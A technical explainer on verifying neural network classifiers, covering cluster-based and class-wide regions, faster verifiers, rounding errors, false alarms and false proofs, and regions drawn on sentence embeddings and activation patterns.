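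Gopinath and colleagues converted the counterexamples to images and checked them by eye. Their examples include images of a 1 that the network scores as an 8, a 4 or a 3. This did not surprise them, since MNIST networks were already known to be easy to fool with small changes.

The shape of the region probably also contributed. An L1 ball limits the total change across all 784 pixels, so a few pixels can account for all of that change. If r is 20, for example, the region includes every image that differs from the centroid by 1 in each of 20 pixels, provided the pixel values allow it. The centroid is an average of several images, so the training set may contain nothing quite like it.

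### Faster verifiers

A faster verifier might settle the 12 ACAS Xu clusters on which Reluplex timed out for some or all labels. It would not change the MNIST results, because the counterexamples already found would still be valid. Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* reports an exact method that was up to 19 times faster than Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks, although it ran on several processor cores.

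α,β-CROWN, which won the yearly verification competition in 2025, relies on a method called bound propagation. The earlier network with one ReLU shows how this works. In the region from −1 to 1, the wrong label's lead was max(0, x) − 0.5x − 0.6. The simplest approach bounds each term separately. The ReLU is at most 1 and −0.5x is at most 0.5, so the lead is at most 0.9. This bound is useless, because it combines the ReLU's value at x = 1 with the other term's value at x = −1.

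Bound propagation keeps track of x instead. Between −1 and 1, the ReLU is never above the straight line 0.5x + 0.5. If we substitute this line for the ReLU, the two terms in x cancel and the lead is at most −0.1. This proves the property without splitting the ReLU into two cases.

In a larger network, the verifier makes such substitutions layer by layer until it has a linear bound in terms of the inputs. The maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute, because each feature can be set separately to whichever limit gives the higher value. It is also easy for an L2 ball. If the bound is a · x + c, its maximum is

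a · cen + r‖a‖₂ + c

where ‖a‖₂ is the L2 length of the list of coefficients. A verifier of this kind can therefore check an L2 cluster on its full ball instead of on 5% of it.

When the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each piece, often processing many pieces at once on a graphics processor. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) made this step more efficient by using each split to shrink the region. Suppose two features each range from −1 to 1, and a split keeps only inputs where their sum is at least 1. Neither feature can then be negative, so the box of possible inputs shrinks to a quarter of its area. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, so the verifier needs fewer further splits.

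In the best cases, this reduced the number of pieces by 96%. Zhou and colleagues also developed a more precise version that uses the constraint directly to tighten the bound on each neuron. One round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for a general-purpose solver that they stopped after ten iterations. These gains come from standard benchmarks, where the regions are mostly small balls or boxes, so the gain on DeepSafe's clusters could differ.

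### One region for a whole class

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) uses regions that each cover most of a class. The classifier detects faults in reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn a satellite. It distinguishes four types of fault, A to D, at three levels of urgency. For faults C and D, the software first converts the sensor readings into a histogram of changes in friction. A small neural network for each fault then labels the histogram. The network for fault C has four labels: no C, C1, C2 and C3.

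Each network has only ten hidden neurons, so Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, always returned an answer. Longuet and colleagues ran one query for each wrong label, as DeepSafe does, but they used the exact version of the query, which looks for an input that the network gives that label.

They began with regions around individual recordings. They made ten noisy copies of a recording, computed a histogram for each, and took the lowest and highest value in each bin. These limits define a box, which they call an envelope. Using 100 noisy copies instead of ten made it only about 2% wider and took about nine times as long. The envelope is still an estimate, because noise could produce a histogram outside it, and some histograms inside it could never result from noise. A proof for the envelope is therefore good evidence of robustness to noise but doesn't guarantee it.

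In these checks, scaling the readings by more than 2% often changed the label, but many of the errors only confused one level of urgency with another. The networks did much better when Longuet and colleagues counted only errors about whether there was a fault. An engineer who mainly wants to avoid missing a fault could therefore run only the query for "no C" on each region with a C label.

They then tried to find one region per class by drawing a box around all the histograms of that class that the network had labelled correctly. Each box ran from zero to the highest value in each bin. The boxes overlapped too much, so they also limited each histogram's weighted sum, which is the sum of each bin's value times its position. A histogram with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in its first three bins has a weighted sum of 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.9 = 2.1. For "no C" they also had to limit the averages of neighbouring bins.

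| Class | Weighted sum | Other limits besides the box | Histograms left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No C | 0.51 to 1 | averages over three and four neighbouring bins | 4 (1.3%) |
| C1 | 1.32 to 1.83 | none | 30 (11%) |
| C3 | 2.56 to 4.29 | none | 0 |

Marabou proved that the network gives the right class label throughout each of these three regions. Longuet and colleagues found no suitable limits for C2 or for any class of fault D. Fault D may be harder because its classes are more alike. The algorithm labelled about 19% of the D2 recordings as D3.

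Three regions here replace many small clusters, and every limit is linear, so Marabou could check each region exactly as defined. But the limits were chosen to separate the classes as the network assigns them, using only histograms that it had already labelled correctly. The proofs show where the network always outputs C1. It remains an assumption, as in DeepSafe, that C1 is also the true label of every unseen histogram in the region.

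The software that produces the histograms was too complex to verify, so the proofs also leave it out. This matters less for the class regions, because the satellite could compute a histogram, test it against the limits, and know whether a proof covers the network's answer. The University of York's guidance page *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* suggests using DeepSafe's regions as run-time guards in the same way.

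### The network that actually runs

Verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer in a drone or satellite rounds its results, so the order of the calculations can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it rounds back to 100 each time, but if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but a network adds up thousands of numbers, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and even how many inputs the computer processes at once.

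*No Soundness in the Real World* shows that rounding can invalidate a proof. It presents networks that behave normally in exact arithmetic but give wrong labels under certain rounding conditions. Every verifier tested, including an earlier relative of α,β-CROWN, wrongly approved at least some of these networks. Verifying with more digits would not help, because the verifier would still analyse a different calculation from the one the network performs when it runs.

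These networks were designed to deceive, so we can't infer from the result how often rounding would invalidate a proof about an ordinary network. For an ordinary network, the danger is greatest where the top two scores are almost equal. One precaution is to require the score of the region's label to exceed every other score by some minimum amount. In DeepSafe's query, this means replacing score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l) with score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l) − δ, where δ is larger than any error that rounding could cause in the difference between the two scores.

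Choosing δ requires a reliable limit on the rounding error, which is easier to obtain if the hardware always performs the same operations in the same order. The paper suggests that verification could then be sound if the verifier follows that order and accounts for the same rounding rules. These conditions are more realistic for a network on a fixed aircraft computer than for one that runs on whatever data-centre machine is available.

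## What happens when the true label changes inside the region?

A proof can be right about what the classifier outputs and still be misleading, because the label the region requires may be wrong for some of its inputs. Suppose a region requires label A, but B is also a possible label. Any meaningful input in the region then falls into one of four cases.

| True label | Classifier answers A | Classifier answers B |
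|---|---|---|
| A | correct, passes the check | mistake, and a counterexample |
| B | mistake, but passes the check | correct, but a counterexample |

The outcomes in the bottom row can occur only if the region isn't label-pure. A false alarm is a counterexample that the classifier in fact labels correctly. A false proof shows that the classifier always answers A in a region where some inputs have true label B. In the toy region from 0.35 to 0.65, where the true label switches at 0.6, the perfect classifier produces a false alarm at 0.62 and the trained classifier gets a false proof.

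False alarms are easier to catch than false proofs, because only a false alarm comes with a specific input that a person can look at. The verifier's calculation doesn't use the true labels, so a faster or more precise verifier would not catch false proofs either. If we move the true switch from 0.6 to 0.66, the trained classifier becomes right throughout the region and the proof is no longer false, but the verifier's calculation stays the same.

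### The missing step in DeepSafe's argument

Given a proof that the network outputs label l throughout the region (F(x) = l), the DeepSafe preprint by Gopinath and colleagues concludes that its hypothesis about the true labels (label(x) = l) must also hold.

A proof that F(x) = l throughout the region implies that label(x) = l there only if we also assume that F(x) = label(x), i.e. that the network is right everywhere in the region. But that is what the check was meant to test. The argument has to start from the label instead. If we already have good reason to believe that label(x) = l throughout the region, then a proof that F(x) = l shows that the network is right there.

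The confusion starts slightly earlier in the preprint, which describes the verifier's query as the negation of the hypothesis. The negation would be that some input has a true label different from the region's label, but the query searches for an input where the network scores another label at least as high as the region's label.

In their section on threats to validity, Gopinath and colleagues concede that the cluster's label and the network's output may match but be wrong for part of the region. They attribute this to training data that are not representative enough. This seems right, and it makes false proofs more likely than one might expect, because the region and the network both come from the same data. If the data contain no B examples in some area, the cluster there will contain only A examples, and the network will probably have learned to output A there too.

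The preprint also reports that domain experts confirmed the 18 fully proved ACAS Xu clusters as safe. Expert review can provide evidence that the proof can't, but the preprint doesn't explain what the experts examined.

### How common are false alarms?

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, counted false alarms in ordinary local robustness checks. They ran α,β-CROWN on small balls centered on 1,000 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. There were too many counterexamples for people to examine, so they used an ensemble of other classifiers in place of a human expert, with nine classifiers for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. A label is acceptable for an image if at least three of the nine, or four of the 13, choose it, so an ambiguous image can have more than one acceptable label. A counterexample is a false alarm if the tested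 network gave it an acceptable label.

| Network | Radius | Counterexamples | False alarms | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.03 | 695 | 48 | 6.9% |
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.05 | 881 | 49 | 5.6% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.03 | 340 | 30 | 8.8% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.05 | 584 | 33 | 5.7% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.03 | 313 | 16 | 5.1% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.05 | 507 | 14 | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, base | 0.03 | 615 | 12 | 2.0% |
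| CIFAR-10, deep | 0.03 | 691 | 18 | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 0.03 | 925 | 45 | 4.9% |

The paper's summary lists false alarm rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but each rate comes from a single network at a single radius. Across the six MNIST settings, 190 of 3,320 counterexamples (5.7%) were false alarms. Across the three CIFAR-10 networks, 75 of 2,231 (3.4%) were false alarms.

On all three MNIST networks, the false alarm rate was lower at the larger radius, although we might expect larger balls to cross more class boundaries and so cause more false alarms. This may be because the verifier returns only one counterexample per ball, and a larger ball can also contain more real mistakes.

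Afzal and colleagues then checked the ensemble's verdicts by eye for the first MNIST row and the first CIFAR-10 row. In the MNIST row, 13 of the 48 supposed false alarms were real mistakes, and 44 of the 647 supposed mistakes were false alarms. The corrected count is 48 − 13 + 44 = 79 false alarms among 695 counterexamples, or 11.4%. The paper reports 12.86%, which can't be right because it also reports 88.63% real mistakes, and the two add up to more than 100%. In the CIFAR-10 row, the corrected count is 35 false alarms among 615 counterexamples, or 5.7%.

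The ensemble therefore identified only 35 of the 79 false alarms on MNIST and 8 of the 35 on CIFAR-10. The rates in the table are probably too low. They also apply to small balls around single images, and the rate for cluster-based regions could be quite different.

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, got a similar result using mostly human judgement. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist small changes, altering each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. The network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, then labelled those images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

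That left 727 invalid images. For 39% of these, or about 284, most of the people chose the same new label as the network. If we trust their judgement, these are false alarms and make up about 11% of the 2,629. The other invalid images showed no clear object, so they may have no true label, and requiring a particular answer for them makes little sense.

This is a small study, and people may have misread some of the 284 images even before the attack. But it casts doubt on how far we can rely on measured gaps between classes. If all meaningful CIFAR-10 images from different classes were at least 0.212 apart, as the training images are, a change of 0.031 could never turn one class into another. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, gives two more examples from a lecture, where the audience chose from a short list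 of classes for images altered within the same limit. Most agreed with the classifier that a house was now a road and a sea was now a mountain.

### Allowing more than one label

Afzal and colleagues propose to reduce false alarms by allowing a set of labels. Let E(x) be the set of labels that the ensemble accepts for the image x at the centre of the ball. The classifier passes if its answer is in E(x) at the centre and everywhere else in the ball. The verifier therefore looks for an input x′ in the ball and a label i outside the set such that

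score(x′, i) ≥ score(x′, j) for every j in E(x)

In one example, the ensemble accepted both 1 and 7 as labels for an image of a 7. The standard check had returned a nearby image that the network labelled 1. With both labels allowed, the verifier found an image that the network labelled 8, which was a real mistake.

They checked the results by eye for the two-layer MNIST network at radius 0.03.

| Result | One label required | Set of labels allowed |
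|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 79 | 22 |
| Real mistakes | 616 | 660 |
| Proofs | 294 | 307 |
| Timeouts | 4 | 4 |

The share of counterexamples that were false alarms fell from 11.4% to 3.2%. Both runs covered 993 images, so the 57 fewer false alarms correspond to 13 more proofs and 44 more real mistakes. A false alarm can therefore keep the verifier from finding a real mistake elsewhere in the same ball, because the verifier stops at the first counterexample.

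The 13 extra proofs are weaker than ordinary ones. If the allowed set is {1, 7} and the ball contains an unmistakable 7 that the network labels 1, the network still passes. Afzal and colleagues did not count how many such mistakes the proofs missed. In the toy region, allowing both A and B would approve every possible classifier, but with ten labels and two allowed, a proof still rules out the other eight.

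Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, had already proposed a related property. They first require the k labels with the highest scores to stay the same throughout the ball. For k above 1, this does not relax ordinary robustness. A network might always rank the label 7 first, with 1 second in one part of the ball and 9 second in another. It would pass the ordinary check but fail this one for k = 2. They therefore relax the rule so that it only has to hold for some k up to a chosen limit. In another version, an expert in the application lists groups of labels that are acceptable to confuse, and the top k labels must also fall within one group. The expert thus decides which mistakes matter, whereas the ensemble only measures which labels other classifiers confuse.

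### Evidence of false proofs

Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a classifier fail, provides evidence that a classifier can provably give the same answer throughout a region and still be wrong in part of it. An invariance-based adversarial example is altered so that its true label changes but the classifier's answer doesn't, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. If such an example lies in the region, the classifier's answer is wrong for that input, so the proof doesn't establish that the classifier is correct throughout the region.

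Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, argued that making a classifier more robust to ordinary adversarial examples can make it more vulnerable to invariance-based ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on MNIST. They altered images automatically and by hand, and asked 40 people to label the results.

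One of their classifiers was provably robust at a radius of 0.4 for 87% of test images. On the automatically altered images, it matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). So for at least 33% of these images, the classifier kept the original label while people saw a different digit. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time.

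A radius of 0.4 is very large for MNIST. It lets a white stroke fade from 1 to 0.6 and the black background rise from 0 to 0.4, which leaves room to draw a different digit at a similar brightness. It is also more than half of 0.737, the smallest distance between two MNIST training images with different labels. Balls of radius 0.4 around those two images overlap, so no classifier could give every point in each ball the label of the image at its center. These results show that false proofs occur with real images, but not how often they occur in small regions. Tramèr and colleagues report that training for small radii can also make a classifier ignore changes that matter.

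Training a classifier until more regions pass verification is a problem when the true label changes inside a region, because it rewards the classifier for giving one answer throughout that region.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried to train an MNIST network against both ordinary and invariance-based adversarial examples. They tested it on 100 ordinary examples and 100 invariance-based ones that Tramèr and colleagues had made by hand.

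| Training | Correct on ordinary adversarial examples | Agrees with people on invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 80% |
| Ordinary adversarial examples | 89% | 58% |
| Ordinary examples first, then invariance-based ones | 52% | 67% |
| Both kinds together | 79% | 71% |

Training on both kinds gave the best compromise, but each score was about ten percentage points below the best in its column. The network was small and its results fluctuated during training, so the exact figures matter less than the tradeoff. None of these scores comes from a proof, so a classifier trained on both kinds would still need its regions checked for changes in the true label.

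Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered CIFAR-10 images so heavily that they became hard to recognise, yet the network's answer never changed. A second, independently trained network recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered images, and a pilot with five people also found a gap between their answers and the original network's. The changes were far larger than in most verification work, and an unrecognisable image may have no true label, so this is only indirect evidence of false proofs. But the original network remained almost fully confident, and detectors based on its confidence flagged none of the images. We therefore can't rely on low confidence to show where the true label has changed.

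### What each remedy costs

Some remedies reduce both errors, while others deal only with false alarms.

| Remedy | False alarms | False proofs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the regions | fewer | fewer | less of the input space checked |
| Drop sparse clusters | probably fewer | probably fewer | no check where data are scarce |
| Allow a set of labels | fewer | fewer, because the proof claims less | mistakes between allowed labels pass |
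| Ask experts about counterexamples | caught afterwards | no effect | a judgement for every counterexample |
| Ask experts about the region | fewer | fewer | a rule for the region, or many fresh labels |

Shrinking a region around the same centre never introduces either error, because any part of a label-pure region is also label-pure. The toy region is centred at 0.5 with a radius of 0.15, and any radius below 0.1 would exclude the switch at 0.6. But nobody knows how far to shrink a real region, and with five features, cutting the radius by a third removes about 87% of the volume. The classifier may also make real mistakes in the part no longer checked.

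Dropping sparse clusters, as DeepSafe does, has a similar drawback. The classifier had the least data to learn from there, so real mistakes may be more common. Even a dense cluster's region can contain inputs from a rare class that is missing from the data.

Asking experts about counterexamples is practical when there are few of them, as with the six ACAS Xu clusters, where the experts could also say which inputs were realistic. To find false proofs, people have to look inside regions that have already passed. They can take data points from a region, alter them as much as the region allows, and check whether the label has changed. An algorithm like the one Tramèr and colleagues used can propose the altered images. A single image that people confidently label differently shows that the region isn't label-pure, though finding none doesn't prove that it is. People still have to label the images,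 because Rauter and colleagues found that algorithm's labels unreliable and asked ten people to relabel 500 of its images.

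## Should regions be drawn on raw inputs or on learned features?

Most of the regions so far are sets of raw inputs, such as pixel values or sensor readings. We can also draw regions on features, the numbers that a trained model computes from a raw input. If the model gives similar features to inputs with the same true label, one region can hold much more of a class. But it is harder to tell which real inputs the region contains, and the features may repeat the classifier's mistakes.

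### Where raw distance goes wrong

Suppose an image of the digit 1 is a vertical line of 20 white pixels (value 1) on a black background (value 0). Moving the line one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels by 1 each, so the new image is √40, or about 6.3, from the original in L2 distance. Erasing the line changes only 20 pixels, so a blank image is about 4.5 away. Any L2 ball around the original that contains the shifted digit therefore contains the blank image.

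Geng and colleagues found a similar problem with a real MNIST test image of a 1. Changing the nearest training image by at most 0.2 per pixel was enough to make the network classify it as an 8, and the test image was further away than that. Any ball around the training image large enough to contain the test image would therefore fail the check.

Raw text is no better for drawing regions. "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" ask for the same information but share only the word "a". "Are you a chump?" differs from the first question by one word but asks something else.

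An embedding model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and its developers train it to give similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. A classifier also computes features in its hidden layers, which lie between the input and the final scores. The final layer can only take weighted sums of these features, so training tends to give similar features to inputs with the same label.

Two small networks illustrate this on the earlier example, where A lay at (0, 0) and (1, 1), B lay at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and a decision tree needed four boxes to separate them. The first network computes the features max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x), and outputs B if their sum is at least 0.5. The second computes max(0, x + y) and max(0, x + y − 1), and outputs B if the first feature minus twice the second is at least 0.5.

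| Input | Label | First network's features | Second network's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | A | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (0, 1) | B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | unknown | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Both networks label the four data points correctly. The first gives the two A points identical features, although they lie at opposite corners of a square, and the second does the same for the two B points.

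### Points that no input produces

The first network gives the input (0.5, 0.5) the features of an A point, while the second gives it the features of a B point. A feature region is therefore defined only for the model that computes the features, and retraining that model can change which inputs the region contains.

Feature space also contains points that no input can produce. The first network's features can't both be positive, because x − y and y − x have opposite signs. The smallest box around its two B points is the square from 0 to 1 in each feature. Inputs can reach only two of the square's edges, and both A points land at (0, 0), the corner where those edges meet.

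If a verifier proves that the rest of the network gives one label throughout a box of learned features, every input whose features fall in that box gets that label. But if the verifier finds a counterexample, it may be a point that no input maps to.

### Boxes around sentence embeddings

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) studies classifiers that could screen a chatbot's input for questions that need a controlled answer. The first data set, R-U-A-Robot, has 6,800 sentences, half of which ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine. The second has 2,917 questions, of which 1,417 are medical. The sentences the classifier should catch are called positive.

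The features came from an embedding model called Sentence-BERT and were reduced to 30 per sentence. A small network classified them and got about 94% of test sentences right on each data set. Only this small network was verified. BERT, on which Sentence-BERT builds, has about 110 million parameters in its base version, and the paper puts the limit of the best verifier at tens of millions.

Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023), in *ANTONIO*, had already published a tool that draws the regions and writes the verifier's queries. Its basic region is the smallest box around a set of embedded sentences. If xᵢⱼ is feature j of sentence i, the box contains every point z that satisfies

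minᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ zⱼ ≤ maxᵢ xᵢⱼ for every feature j

The tool first rotates the data so that the directions of greatest spread line up with the axes. For example, points along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) need a box of area 1, but after rotation they fit in one with almost no area. The convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the points, would be tighter, but the work to compute it grows as p^(m/2) for p points with m features, which is about 5 trillion for seven sentences with 30 features.

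| Region | What it encloses | Labels it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Single box | all positive sentences | positive only |
| Shrunk box | the single box, cut back to exclude known sentences of the other class | both classes |
| Clustered boxes | each K-Means cluster of the positive sentences | positive only, or both if also shrunk |
| Cubes | every point within a fixed L-infinity distance of one positive sentence | positive only |
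| Reworded boxes | one positive sentence and its machine-made variants | positive only, assuming that the variants keep the label |

All five start from sentences of one class, but only shrinking also uses the positions of sentences from the other class. For each negative sentence inside the box, the algorithm finds the nearer side of the box along each feature and counts how many positive sentences the box would lose if that side moved just past the negative one. It then makes the move that loses the fewest positive sentences.

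Suppose the positive sentences are at (0, 0), (1, 3), (4, 1) and (4, 4), and a negative one is at (3, 3.5). Lowering the upper limit on the first feature from 4 to just under 3 would exclude two positive sentences. Lowering the upper limit on the second feature to just under 3.5 would exclude only (4, 4), so the algorithm lowers that one.

The negative sentence is now just outside the box, but close variants of it may still be inside. If the network labels those variants correctly, the box can never pass, as Casadio and colleagues point out, and its failure is a false alarm.

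A reworded box encloses one sentence and its variants, rather than many different sentences. The variants come from typing errors, changes to single words, or full rewordings by a language model. For example, a box around "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and six word-level variants encloses seven points.

### Larger boxes catch more sentences but fail more often

The next table gives the share of regions that ERAN, a fast but incomplete verifier, proved for a network with ordinary training. It also gives the share of new variants of the positive sentences that fell inside any region, verified or not. The reworded boxes use word-level changes for R-U-A-Robot and rewordings by the language model Polyjuice for the medical data.

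| Regions | R-U-A-Robot: verified | R-U-A-Robot: new sentences inside | Medical: verified | Medical: new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shrunk box | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |
| 250 clustered boxes | 0.4% | not reported | 4.1% | not reported |
| Cubes of radius 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Cubes of radius 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Reworded boxes | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

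The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no new sentences. The shrunk box contains the most, but it is mostly empty. For R-U-A-Robot, it has about 2 × 10¹⁶ times the total volume of the reworded boxes but contains only three percentage points more of the new sentences. A verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer throughout that empty space.

Shape matters as well as size. On the medical data, the reworded boxes have about 200 times the average volume of the larger cubes, but ERAN proved ten times as many of them. (In 30 dimensions, making every side 19% longer is enough to multiply the volume by 200.)

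The 47.7% figure is less impressive than it looks. It is the share of new sentences that fall inside any of the reworded boxes, although Casadio and colleagues present it as the share inside verified regions. ERAN verified fewer than 2% of those boxes. The new sentences are also variants of the sentences the boxes enclose, so we should expect many of them to fall close to them.

A better verifier can verify more of the boxes. Marabou, a complete verifier, verified 12% of the reworded boxes for R-U-A-Robot and 62% for the medical data. Training the network on the worst points inside such boxes raised these shares to 45% and 82%. For the medical network trained this way, α,β-CROWN verified 88%. Marabou's share was probably lower because it ran out of time on some boxes.

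### Sentences with another meaning

In a second experiment, Casadio and colleagues mixed all three kinds of variant and counted only the sentences inside verified boxes. With their best setup, Marabou verified 21.9% of the R-U-A-Robot boxes, and those verified boxes contained 21.7% of the positive variants. For the medical data, it verified 73.5% of the boxes, which contained 70.6% of the variants.

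The test sentences may not be new. The test used 44,013 variants for R-U-A-Robot and 15,530 for the medical data, exactly as many as Casadio and colleagues generated to build the boxes. If they are the same sentences, most are inside their boxes by construction, which would explain why the two percentages are so close.

They also checked how often a verified box contained a variant of a negative sentence. For R-U-A-Robot, 3 of 3,400 boxes did, an error rate of 0.09%. But Marabou had verified only about 744 of the boxes, so the rate among verified boxes is 0.4%. The negative variants they found included "You a chump". Of the 9,631 test sentences inside verified boxes, 101, or about 1%, came from the negative class. None of the 12,709 negative variants in the medical data fell inside a verified box.

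This test doesn't detect variants of positive sentences that have lost their positive meaning, which may be a bigger source of error. Two people judged 50 R-U-A-Robot rewordings by Vicuna, the language model in this experiment. One decided that the original label was now wrong for 20% of them, and the other for 24%. If one in five rewordings is wrong and the errors are independent, about 59% of boxes with four such rewordings contain at least one sentence with the wrong label.

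The real share could be lower. The two judges often disagreed about which rewordings were wrong, and the best setup first discarded rewordings whose embeddings were too far from the original's. This filter removed about a third of Vicuna's rewordings of positive R-U-A-Robot sentences. But it isn't reliable, because a sentence can stay close in meaning and still need a different label. For example, both judges gave a high similarity score to a reworded question about whether a computer with feelings is a machine or a person, but agreed that its label had changed.

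Changing the embedding model from one with 22 million parameters to one with 2.7 billion also cut the share of verified medical boxes from 73.5% to 24.9%. The larger model spread the variants over a much greater volume. On R-U-A-Robot, training on the larger model's boxes also made the classifier label far too many sentences positive. The share of flagged sentences that were really positive fell from 97% to 60%. Training for more proofs carries this risk when a region may contain more than one true label.

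### Activation patterns

Geng and colleagues define regions using the classifier's neurons, so they don't need a distance. A ReLU neuron is active for an input if its output is positive and inactive otherwise. An activation pattern requires some neurons to be active and some to be inactive, and leaves the rest free. The region is the set of all inputs that follow the pattern.

To find a pattern for one label, they run all the training images with that label through the network. A tolerance δ between 0.5 and 1 decides which neurons go into the pattern:

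- A neuron must be active if it is active for at least a share δ of the images.
- A neuron must be inactive if it is active for at most a share 1 − δ of them.

In their small example, ten points share a label and the network has six neurons. Eight points produce the states + − − + − + and two produce + + − + − +, where + means active. With δ = 1, the pattern fixes every neuron except the second, and all ten points follow it. Lowering δ to 0.8 makes the region smaller, because the second neuron must then also be inactive and only eight points follow the pattern.

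The share of images that follow the whole pattern can be much smaller than δ, because the method checks each neuron separately. Suppose there are 100 images and 100 neurons, and each neuron is inactive for just one image, a different image for each neuron. Each neuron is then active for 99% of the images, so with δ = 0.99 the pattern requires all 100 neurons to be active. No image follows this pattern, because each has one inactive neuron.

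The following table adds up the results for the 10,000 MNIST test images over all ten digits.

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

The verifier analyses the whole network from the pixels onwards, so this region is a set of actual inputs, unlike a box of embeddings. Any counterexample is therefore an image, though it may look like noise. Fixing a neuron's state also makes the neuron linear, which leaves the verifier with fewer cases to check.

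Geng and colleagues used Marabou to prove that the network classifies as 1 every input that follows the pattern for 1 at δ = 0.99. That region contains 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, whereas small balls around the training images contained no test images. They also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits at this setting. At δ = 1, they could construct an input that follows both patterns for any pair of digits.

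The result for 1 does not hold for every digit. The verifier found an input that follows the pattern for 9 and lies within 0.3 of one test image, but for which the same network scores 4 at least as high as 9. The pattern for 9 therefore fails the full check at δ = 0.99.

A region can also combine a pattern with a ball. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST balls from the 2021 verification competition that had known counterexamples, and checked only the inputs in each ball that also followed the pattern. At δ = 0.99, all seven passed at a radius of 0.05, and six passed at 0.3. The original counterexamples still exist but fall outside the pattern, so the proof doesn't cover them. On CIFAR-10, three of seven balls passed at a radius of 0.12 with δ = 0.9, and that check ruled out only one wrong label.

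One pattern per label may be too few if a class has several distinct forms. Gopinath and other colleagues had earlier trained a decision tree on the neurons of a single layer, and Geng and colleagues note that this approach can capture many patterns.

### Boxes that raise an alarm

*Outside the Box* (2019) monitors a network while it runs, using boxes around the outputs of its layers. A box can record the range of a neuron's values, while an activation pattern records only whether the neuron is active. To detect novelties, such as an image of something absent from the training data, the monitor can raise an alarm when a new input's values fall outside the boxes. The paper reports that this works well on standard image benchmarks and needs little computation.

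Empty space in a box can make verification fail because of points that no input produces. It can also make a monitor miss a strange input that lands there. To reduce this risk, *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) groups the feature values with K-Means, then draws a separate box around each cluster.

For example, suppose two neurons have values between 0 and 1 for half of the A images and between 9 and 10 for the other half. A single box around all of these values runs from 0 to 10 in each direction and has an area of 100. Using a separate box for each half reduces the total area to 2, and an input at (5, 5) now triggers an alarm because it falls outside both boxes. K-Means doesn't need labels for this step, because the aim is to remove empty space. The paper notes that other clustering methods would also work and leaves open which is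 best.

### When the classifier defines its own test

Suppose we use the toy classifier's score, 0.932x − 0.647, as the only feature and define the A region as all inputs with a score below zero. The region is label-pure because its data points, at 0, 0.3 and 0.4, are all labelled A. Proving that the classifier outputs A throughout the region is trivial, because the region is defined that way. But the true label changes at 0.6, while the classifier's output changes at about 0.69, so the classifier is wrong between those two points.

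Any other classifier that labels the five data points correctly, such as one that switches at 0.5, would also pass its own version of this check, so passing it is no evidence that the classifier is right.

Features from hidden layers have the same problem to a lesser degree. The closer a layer is to the output, the more closely its features follow the classifier's predictions. If a network has learned to classify certain 7s as 1s, its later layers will probably place them among the 1s. A region drawn around that group would then pass the check despite containing the misclassified 7s.

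Labels that weren't used to train the network or choose the region can reveal such mistakes. The MNIST test images weren't used to find the activation patterns. At δ = 0.99, 7,839 of them follow a pattern, and 24 of those have a different label from the pattern's. None of the 959 that follow the pattern for the digit 1 has a different label, so the earlier formula for fresh labels limits that region's impurity to about 0.3% with 95% confidence. However, Geng and colleagues show a test image with the recorded label 7 that follows the verified pattern for 1, which doesn't match their count of zero. With one such image, the limit rises to about 0.5%. Both limits apply only to images drawn in the same way as the MNIST test set.

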